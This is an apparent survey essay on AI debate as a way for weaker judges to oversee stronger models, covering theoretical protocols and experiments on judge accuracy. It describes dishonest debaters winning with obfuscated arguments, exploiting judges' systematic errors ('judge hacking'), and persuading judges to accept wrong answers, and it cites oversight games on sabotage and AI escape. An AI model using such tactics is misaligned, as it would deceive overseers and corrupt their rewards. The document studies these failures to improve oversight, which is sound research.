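In 1992 the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that a fast checker can verify the same class of problems, PSPACE, by putting partly random questions to a single untrusted prover with no opponent. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain why debate is still needed. Shamir's method requires an exact definition of what counts as correct. Human judgement has no such definition, so a computer can only ask a person and accept the answer. Shamir's theorem does not hold for problems that depend on such answers, but two competing provers can still make efficient checking possible. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael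 Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, gives single-prover methods for some special cases, such as calculations whose result holds even if a small share of the answers are wrong.

### True facts and wrong verdicts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) was the first detailed study of when debate fails to favour the truth. It analyses a simplified game in which debaters take turns revealing facts. The debaters cannot lie, and the judge updates on each fact by the laws of probability but doesn't consider why a debater chose to reveal it. The true answer wins if each side has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact, but the verdict can be as wrong as possible if the question depends on even one more fact than a side can reveal.

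Suppose the question is whether all ten valves in a factory are shut, and they are. The judge initially thinks each valve is equally likely to be open or shut, and each debater may report three facts. The honest debater reports three shut valves, and the other talks about something else. The judge still doesn't know the state of seven valves, so he puts the chance that all ten are shut at 1 in 128, and the false answer wins even though neither debater said anything untrue.

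Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. They describe two more kinds of failure. In the first, an unstable debate, the outcome is uncertain until the end. If the question is whether the number of shut valves is odd or even, the judge stays at 50% until the last valve is known. With other starting beliefs, the judge might be confident after every statement and change sides each time. In the second, a debater reveals a true fact that looks damning but has an innocent explanation. The honest side has to spend one or more turns explaining it, and the dishonest side can repeat this until the judge runs out of patience. A persuader whose strength is supplying facts quickly would be well suited to this tactic.

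They also find that the game works well when every fact is independent evidence. Each fact then shifts the judge by a fixed amount regardless of order, both sides use their strongest points, and the verdict is off only by the difference between what each side left unsaid. They suggest that if swapping the order in which the debaters speak changes the result a great deal, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

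Debaters in the 2018 proposal could make broad claims, which the simplified game doesn't allow. For example, the honest debater could say that all ten valves are shut and challenge the opponent to name one that isn't. Kovařík and Carey think claims like this are critical to debate's success. But an unanswered challenge is evidence for the claim only if an opponent who knew that a flaw existed could locate it.

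### When neither side can find the flaw

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that this condition often fails. *Debate update* (2020) describes their tests, in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. They had already dealt with several simpler tricks. For example, they introduced cross-examination because dishonest debaters would use a vague term and later choose whichever meaning suited them. In the version for AI, the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater, which has no access to the later argument and so can't adjust its answer to fit. Barnes and Christiano found no fix for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which almost every step is sound and neither debater knows where the error is.

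Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that such a number has factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. Asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors, the dishonest debater says no, arguing that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. To say which one, it would need to know something about where the factors lie, and if it could reliably do this for any X, it could factor the number.

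A dishonest debater can use logic to create the same situation for almost any false claim, F. The debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Together these prove F. Because F is false, exactly one of the two assertions must be false, but nobody knows which because nobody knows whether A is true. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

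The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, which is a weak reply because a dishonest debater can say the same about any long, *correct* argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls trustworthy and the other says contains an error, and a series of spot checks in which no error appears.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a careful judge, since the honest side could explain that factoring is notoriously hard, so failing to find a factor means little. The physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying that looked no different from an honest one. Honest arguments were unwieldy too. Two that they began writing out had around 30 claims each before they were half finished. For the honest side to win,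 the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn it. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument. An expert may be rightly confident because of long experience but unable to set out the reasons in steps a layperson could check.

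This weakens the case that the truth advantage grows with skill. The dishonest debater here wins because it is easier to build a convoluted argument than to find the flaw in it, not because it is charming or says things it knows to be false. If both debaters become more capable, the dishonest one can build a more convoluted argument, and the flaw can remain just as hard to find.

### Three replies

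*Doubly-efficient debate*, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, requires one debater, Alice, to write out every step of her reasoning in a form that a person could check. Her opponent, Bob, names one step as faulty, and the judge looks only at that step. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win this game with a manageable (polynomial) amount of computing, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the basic version, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

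The protocol can also handle questions on which people disagree. In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She has to state the probability that a person would agree the flaw exists, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. This works as long as small errors in these estimates do not add up to a large error in the final answer.

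The drawback is how much Alice has to write. The 2018 game was attractive because nobody had to write out the whole tree. The length may be acceptable for a proof that already exists on paper, because Bob can go through it line by line. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a chain of reasoning that is short for an AI may become impossibly long when spelled out for a human.

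Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), keeps the tree but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each one is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim on which his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob wins.

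Suppose Alice offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she gains very little. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by about one point, so she no longer benefits from obfuscation.

To stop a dishonest Bob from casting the same mild doubt on every part of a correct argument, the protocol requires a condition called *stability*. An argument is stable with a value of ρ if changing the probability of each smaller claim by a small amount changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times as much. If the question is whether most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is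 4. To deny the conclusion, Bob has to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some study, and Alice can catch him. When a conclusion depends on a list of claims that must *all* be true, a longer list lets Bob exaggerate less about each one. With ten such claims, ρ is 10, and he can deny the conclusion while being off by only ten points on each.

When the only available arguments are unstable, an honest estimator can still defeat a false claim, but an honest prover may fail to establish a true one. The method therefore errs towards rejecting answers, which is better for supervision than accepting false ones, though it would discard many correct answers that depend on a long chain of steps. The guarantee also holds on average across many questions rather than for each one. The computation Bob needs grows so steeply with the number of claims per step that Alice can offer only a few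 at a time. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that introduced an error into the main theorem. Three co-authors found and corrected the error, and the current version dates from July 2026.

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick one of her claims at random for the debate to continue on. Suppose Alice claims that each of 66 papers, out of 99, supports her. If most of the 99 do not, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so a random pick will land on a false one at least a quarter of the time. If she claims only 50, a single mistake would reverse the result, and Bob can object for that reason alone.

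Honesty is now each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does, but catching a liar reliably still takes repeated debates. With ρ at 4 and three levels of claims, one debate exposes a false answer at least 1 time in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing it. Checking the whole tree, with 99 claims under each claim, would take about 970,000 judgements. The paper also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems if it can only ask for human judgements and has no other knowledge of how people judge.

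*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge must read, in bits (yes-or-no symbols), and calls this number *debate query complexity*. Suppose Alice writes down the result of each step in a million-step calculation. Bob names the step he disputes, which takes about 20 bits, and the judge then reads three more bits for the result of that step and its two inputs. Every problem that debate can solve efficiently can be debated so that the amount the judge reads grows only as the logarithm of the size of the question. When the answer depends on every part of the question, the judge cannot read much less, because a shorter message from Bob could not distinguish between all the places where an error might be.

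This result is encouraging about how much human time debate needs, but it does not address obfuscation, because it again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the faulty step. The paper lists as open questions whether the figure holds with realistic debaters and whether debates between actual language models come close to it.

### What the theory assumes about the judge

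None of these theorems involves persuasion in the ordinary sense. The judge is a procedure that answers one small question at the end, and confidence, warmth or padding can't influence it. With such a judge and perfect play, truth has the largest possible advantage. That advantage depends on several assumptions when the judge is a person or a language model.

The judge has to get the last question right. Most of the proofs define the truth as the human's answer, so that answer cannot be wrong. The 2023 protocol tolerates disagreement among raters, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some kinds of question. A debater that could steer the argument towards one of those questions would win with a falsehood, and training debaters to win rewards them for learning to do this. The honest debater has to predict human judgements accurately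 enough to know which steps a person will accept.

The judge also has to follow the debate's rules, some of which are unnatural. A debater who makes ten points and is caught in one falsehood should lose, even if the other nine are sound. Irving and colleagues worried about a case in which Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. The judge should rule for Alice but may still believe Bob. They also noted that many judgements depend on weighing several lines of evidence together, whereas a debate follows only one.

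Finally, the judge has to check the disputed step. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. They added a critic, a debater that assesses another model's answer. The critic made the judge more accurate in three pairs. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In those pairs, the judge became much less likely to check the answer after the critic had spoken, and instead summarised the critic's objection as testimony.

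## Whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate

In 2024, Khan and colleagues published the best-known test of whether skill helps a truthful debater more than a lying one. Its models, which included GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, are now several generations old. Most later experiments keep part of its design and change the rest, so their results are easiest to understand in comparison with it.

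### Questions about a hidden story

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They used science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words and kept only hard questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not, a setup called *information asymmetry*.

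A judge who hasn't read a story can't tell its real plot from an invented one, so the debaters could quote from the text, and software marked every quotation that matched it exactly. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only the marked quotations. In each of three rounds, a debater could write 150 words and a consultant 300, so the judge read at most 900 words in either procedure. Making more claims seems to have given AI much of its advantage in the political conversations, but these word limits kept anyone from winning just by doing that.

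The researchers made the debaters more persuasive with *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N versions of its argument and a second model picks the one a judge would find most convincing. Like the judge, the second model hadn't seen the story, so it could select only for how strong an argument seemed. The results below are for N = 16.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Human judges | Model judges |
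|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Judge reads the story | about 89% | 92.5% |

The human figure in the last row comes from earlier research and is probably a little low for these questions. Even so, people who read a short debate did nearly as well as people who read the whole story. The debate judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. Khan and colleagues found that judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and answered 94% of those correctly. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

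Human judges did worse with consultancy than with debate because they struggled when the consultant defended a wrong answer. Model judges gained only six points from consultancy over having no help.

### What happened as debaters grew more persuasive

Khan and colleagues then varied persuasiveness by building 20 debaters from four language models, using different amounts of best-of-N selection and, for some, a step in which the model revised its argument after criticism. In a tournament, each debater received one Elo rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Models were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this truth advantage was larger for the debaters that won more often overall. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. By the Elo formula, a judge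 accuracy of 76% corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 points.

In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because selection improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending incorrect ones, which left selection more room to improve their deception. Selection presumably also helps a debater who defends a wrong answer, but the opposing debater can quote the story in rebuttal.

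The finding that judges are more accurate when debaters are more persuasive is the best evidence that persuasiveness can be useful for oversight, but it leaves unclear whether the gain comes from better rhetoric or from better use of evidence. The strongest predictor of a debater's persuasiveness was its underlying language model, and debaters built on GPT-4-Turbo were the most persuasive. A better model is probably more eloquent, but it is also better at understanding a story and finding the sentence that settles the question. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had made a weak case, generally by choosing poor quotations. Debaters that were better at finding evidence would fix that problem, but more eloquent ones might not.

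Later work supports the suspicion that ability matters more than selection for persuasion. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also found that stronger debater models made judges more accurate, although by less than in the earlier research. Best-of-N selection had little effect on accuracy. To select arguments, Kenton and colleagues asked a model to choose the most persuasive one, whereas Khan and colleagues scored each by how a judge was likely to respond to it. Kenton and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence that more capable debaters improve accuracy than that optimising debaters to persuade does.

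Khan and colleagues name two further limits. Their models had all been trained with RLHF, which tends to make them honest, and a model set on deceiving might behave differently. The result also depends on verified quotations. Without them, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a version of the story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### How much depends on hidden evidence

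Experiments on debate before 2024 gave conflicting results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions, but neither one-turn nor two-turn debates made human judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Julian Michael and colleagues, found that judges who couldn't see the text were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The debaters were skilled people, and the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 debated instead.

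In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues tested how general the gains were. They used nine kinds of task, with 128 questions from each, and made about five million calls to language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges ranged from a small model, Gemma 7B, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the others, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, everyone had the same information but the judge was less able.

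Debate beat consultancy on every task, but its advantage over the same judge answering alone was less consistent. When an article was hidden from judges, they did better after a debate than without one, but no better than judges who could read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage.

Information asymmetry explains much of this pattern. A judge who can't see the story starts with almost no evidence, so any accurate quotation helps. Two opposing debaters with a quotation tool in effect find the judge the best passage for each answer. A judge who already has all the evidence needs other help, such as someone to point out a mistake in reasoning, and must then be able to recognise the mistake. Khan and colleagues had also found this in a few small tests without hidden text, in which the judge and debaters were the same model. Debate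 did no better there than having the judge answer directly.

Hidden evidence can't explain all the differences in results. The experiments by Parrish and by Michael also differed in the length of the debates and the skill of the debaters. The human judges tested by Carro and colleagues in 2026 became more accurate after debates about science and technology, even though the debaters had no private text to quote from. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results with model judges may also have been weak because developers train models mainly to answer questions and hardly ever to assess a dispute.

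The distinction matters because supervisors will face both situations. An AI that has spent a week reading a company's records knows things its supervisor doesn't, and could quote the records. When an AI has written a difficult proof, its supervisor may already have all the information but need help understanding it.

### Tasks the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues, in their May 2026 paper on weak judges, studied the second situation with much newer models. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming exercises and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids of coloured cells and applies it to a new grid. Hidden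 tests or a hidden grid determined whether each solution was correct.

The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*. To see why, consider a judge who accepts every solution that Claude Opus 4.6 offers to the grid puzzles. Since about 61% of those solutions are correct, this judge is 61% accurate despite doing no judging at all. An F1 score looks at one kind of verdict at a time. For the verdict "correct", it combines precision, the share of the solutions the judge called correct that really were, with recall, the share of the correct solutions that the judge recognised. The formula is:

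F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The judge that accepts everything gets 0.756 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

Judges' macro-F1 was 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. On grid puzzles, the gain was 14.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro debating and Gemini 3 Flash judging, and 15.7 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. On programming, a large and a medium-sized Qwen3.5 model gained 14.0 points. That gain was 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, which improved its performance in consultancy. The other two pairings, both on programming, showed no significant change, with differences of +1.4 points for two versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and −0.2 points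 for two smaller Qwen models.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. If the verdicts are used as training rewards, accepting wrong solutions is the more useful error to reduce, because it teaches the model to produce more like them, while rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward.

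Pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at telling them apart than a judge who saw only the solution, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was better by less than one point. A review of transcripts with correct verdicts found that judges in the successful pairings worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of them. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases when it heard only from the proposer, but in only 16% to 31% when it also heard from a critic. Every model tested was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that gap could not predict where debate would help.

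The experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone, because it had only five pairings and the two conditions held or failed together in each. A June update by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), also raises doubts about how much the better judges were checking. It added competition mathematics, which brought the total to eight combinations of task and models, and debate beat consultancy in five of them. But in the Qwen pairing that had gained most on programming, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since the questions that defeat a critic tend to be hard. Elasky and colleagues nevertheless conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from judges accepting what a more knowledgeable critic says without checking it. If so,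 a critic that was persuasive and wrong could mislead the judge.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the May experiments. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the full exchange 94% to 99% of the time. This is surprising because, in theory, debate helps judges through back-and-forth argument. A single critique from a model that is good at spotting errors helped judges as much as a full debate and cost less. Rebuttals might still be useful during training, which these experiments did not test.

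Below the June post, a reader objected that macro-F1 favours debate because judges score lower on it when they lean towards one verdict. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 by saying "correct" half the time and about 0.40 by saying it nine times out of ten. Consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often, so part of its lower score might reflect that habit. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the large Qwen pairing on programming, this effect could account for only about one of the 14 points. They also reported plain accuracy, which rose by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Claude and 7.6 for Qwen in the three pairings that had benefited in May. Accounting for the objection makes the gains smaller, but most of each gain remains.

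### Whether forced lying makes consultancy too weak

Debate has beaten consultancy in nearly every study, but consultancy may be too easy to beat. In the usual design, the model argues for a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it does no better than chance. In ordinary use, a model would normally give the answer it thinks is right, so always trusting a good model would work well most of the time. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason.

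The argument for the usual design, in which debaters don't choose which answer to defend, is that it imitates the worst situation a supervisor could face, where a model's answer gives no evidence of whether the model is honest. Someone worried about deceptive AI can't assume that it will choose the true answer. A test that lets models choose may measure only how often today's models happen to be right.

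In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed settling the matter with *open consultancy*, in which the model picks the answer it will defend. Kenton and colleagues compared this with *open debate*, where one debater picks its answer and an opponent has to argue for the other. In open consultancy, judges were just as convinced when the model picked the wrong answer as when it picked the right one. In open debate, they accepted slightly fewer of the right answers but rejected many more of the wrong ones.

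An invented example shows why overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose that in open consultancy a judge accepts 95% of answers, right or wrong. In open debate, the same judge accepts 88% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 86% with consultancy and 83% with debate, so consultancy looks better. If the model is right only 60% of the time, accuracy is 59% with consultancy and 69% with debate. Debate is more accurate whenever the model is right less than about 83% of the time. But the consultancy verdicts are useless as a training reward in either case, because the judge accepts wrong answers as often as right ones.

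Elasky and colleagues also let the proposer defend its own solution, so their main comparison doesn't depend on forced lying. Their June figures include a simpler baseline, in which the judge sees the solution without a defence.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
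| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

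The three pairings that succeeded in May pass this stricter test easily, with judges scoring 15 to 19 points higher after full debate than with the solution alone. In mathematics, however, hearing the proposer defend its solution lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points in every pairing. The gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than with the solution alone, so the critic only offset the loss caused by the proposer's persuasion.

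The objection is right about some of the evidence. When judges are more accurate with debate than with consultancy, it shows that an opponent makes persuasion less harmful, which matters if developers are going to train models on judges' approval anyway. But debate helps a judge only if the judge is more accurate with it than alone, and this has happened reliably only when the debaters had evidence the judge couldn't see or when a critic was clearly more capable than the judge.

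The reader who questioned macro-F1 also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the experiment had tested "a scaffolded grader" rather than debate. On this view, an honest helper improving a judge's marks is weak evidence of what would happen if both speakers were trying to win.

### Making the critic more persuasive

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, a 2026 experiment by Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, used a critic that, by contrast, was instructed never to concede that a solution was right. The researchers also measured something different, the quality of the solutions a judge scores highest. If a model writes 50 solutions to a problem and a weak judge scores them, the highest-scoring solutions should be correct more often than the rest.

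Without a critic, as the researchers selected programs more strongly for the judge's approval, the judge approved more of the chosen programs but fewer of them worked. When they added a critic, stronger selection produced better programs. Letting the proposer answer the critic further improved results on programming and grid puzzles, but worsened them on formal proofs written for the checking program Lean. The benefit of rebuttals on two of the tasks conflicts with what Elasky and colleagues found, although the two teams measured different outcomes.

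The researchers then made the critic more persuasive by choosing, from up to ten critiques, the one that lowered the proposer's score most. Solutions selected against this stronger critic were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than those selected against an ordinary one. A follow-up comment on the post reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but that favouring the critiques that lowered the score most added little in most settings. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. They think a better critic might matter more on harder problems, or against a proposer that had learned to beat the ordinary critic.

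One example compares how two critiques of a program affected a judge's accuracy. The program was meant to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a star-shaped network with N arms of M points each. It used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which is wrong. A weak critique worked through several small cases, described the formula's match with each as accidental, and claimed that it must fail somewhere. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A strong critique used the case of two arms with one point each and gave the true answer as 4, while the formula gives 6. The judge's estimate then fell to zero.

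The true answer for that case is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first point and an average of four more to get from there to the point at the other end. So the winning critic found an input on which the program fails, but miscalculated the correct result. The judge found a definite number convincing and reached the right verdict. It would presumably have been just as convinced by a miscalculation about a program that worked.

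In five of the ten programming problems, choosing the most damaging critique helped because the better critics found numerical counterexamples. On another problem, even the best critic could not find one, and selection made the results worse. The harshest critique there listed supposed flaws and worked through an example that turned out to support the program. Selecting for persuasiveness seems to help when a critic's most persuasive argument is also a check it can carry out.

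### Debaters who believe what they say

All these experiments define lying as defending an answer that the answer key marks wrong. But a model might believe that answer, and then it has no lie to keep consistent. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) separated arguing for a wrong answer from arguing against one's own beliefs. They asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, several times and in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which every model's answers were stable. The models then debated both sides of each question, with a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

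All four models earned higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. But when another model compared individual arguments without being told which model wrote them or what that model believed, it preferred those that went against the writer's beliefs. It judged them clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence.

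Debaters may win when they argue for their own beliefs because the judge already agrees with them, and may write better arguments for the other side because those arguments need more work. Language models learn from similar data and may share many opinions, so the judge often already favours the side that the debater believes. Judges in these debates picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it, and Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part.

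The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether sincere debaters lead judges to the truth. If models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, this helps judges find the correct answer only when those beliefs are accurate. If both debaters share a misconception, the one assigned the correct answer would be arguing against its own belief, and the one defending the misconception would have the advantage.

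### When the judge falls further behind

Debate is meant for judges who are much weaker than the debaters, so it matters how well it works as that gap widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) paired many models of different ability in four games, each with an overseer and a player trying to defeat it. One game was debate, with the judge as the overseer. The others involved finding a liar in a group, spotting sabotage hidden in code, and stopping an AI from escaping in a role-play.

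Engels and colleagues found that more capable judges were more accurate on most of the question sets they used for debate. The debaters' ability made hardly any difference. They find this promising because it suggests that a good judge could cope with extremely persuasive debaters. But it is disappointing for anyone who hoped, after the 2024 experiment, that better debaters alone would make judges more accurate.

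"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimated the chance that a chain of supervision would succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks a stronger one still. The gap between the first model and the last was set at 400 points on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers, which means people would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven. The estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, compared with 13.5% for finding a liar, 10.0% for spotting sabotage and 9.4% for preventing an escape.

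Debate's lead is misleading because a judge choosing between two answers at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% success rate is therefore very close to having no supervision. The estimate extends straight lines fitted to 2025 models, and the chance of success in every game falls further as the gap grows.

Elasky and colleagues' results on grid puzzles suggest that a judge can be accurate despite a wide gap in ability. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%, yet Flash judged solutions very well after hearing from a critic. A judge that can't solve a puzzle can still check whether the cell the critic points to breaks the rule. Many of the questions in Engels and colleagues' debates concerned common misconceptions, which give a weak judge nothing comparable to check.

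## How judges' prior beliefs affect the outcome

Questions about common misconceptions are also hard because many judges already believe the wrong answer. A debate can then favour the true answer and still end in the wrong verdict. Suppose the arguments should lead a sensible judge to multiply the odds on the true answer by four. A judge who began undecided ends up 80% sure of it. A judge who began by giving it a 10% chance, or odds of one to nine, ends at odds of four to nine, or about 31%, and rules for the wrong side.

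When a judge's prior beliefs favor the false answer, the debater defending it benefits without any special tactics. A debater who knows what the judge believes can gain more by basing its arguments on the judge's mistaken beliefs.

### Errors a debater can aim for

*Judge hacking* is reward hacking that exploits a weakness of the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, who tested some of the suggestions in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue there that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. A debater can exploit a systematic error every time, whereas random errors tend to average out over many debates. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore consider it crucial that a judge be accurate on the claims a dishonest debater could reach, even if its average accuracy is high.

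Suppose a judge is always wrong about the same 5% of small claims, and a dishonest debater can choose which of 50 claims the debate ends on. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. So a dishonest debater who knows which claims the judge gets wrong could win most debates, even though the judge is 95% accurate on claims picked at random.

The paper suggests that a diverse jury might help. If three judges vote and their errors are unrelated, the majority misjudges only 0.7% of claims, and the chance of at least one error among the 50 claims falls to about 30%. With seven judges, that chance is about 1%. If the judges all make the same errors, the chance stays at 92% however many of them vote.

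*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), lists "good human input" and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs to work. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, and say researchers have barely examined how people form the judgements that training depends on.

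### Mainstream and sceptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people who had firm opinions about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people from Prolific about their beliefs and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. A mainstream outlook did not guarantee the right answer. For example, someone who believes masks work might wrongly reject the claim that home-made cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones.

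GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It argued over three rounds, citing sources the researchers had given it, and judges could ask questions. Each procedure had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

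Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about the same amount. After consultancy, mainstream judges were less accurate than before and sceptics were more accurate. Final accuracy was therefore higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges but only 4.7 for sceptics, and the difference for sceptics could be due to chance. A test of whether debate's advantage differed between the groups was also inconclusive (p = 0.13).

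Mainstream judges lost accuracy mainly because consultants talked them out of right answers. In the 76 sessions where a mainstream judge began with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, the judge ended with the right answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics in the same position. Figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that judges changed their answer in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed with them. Judges therefore gave way more often than they held firm, although the paper suggests that disagreement often made them resist.

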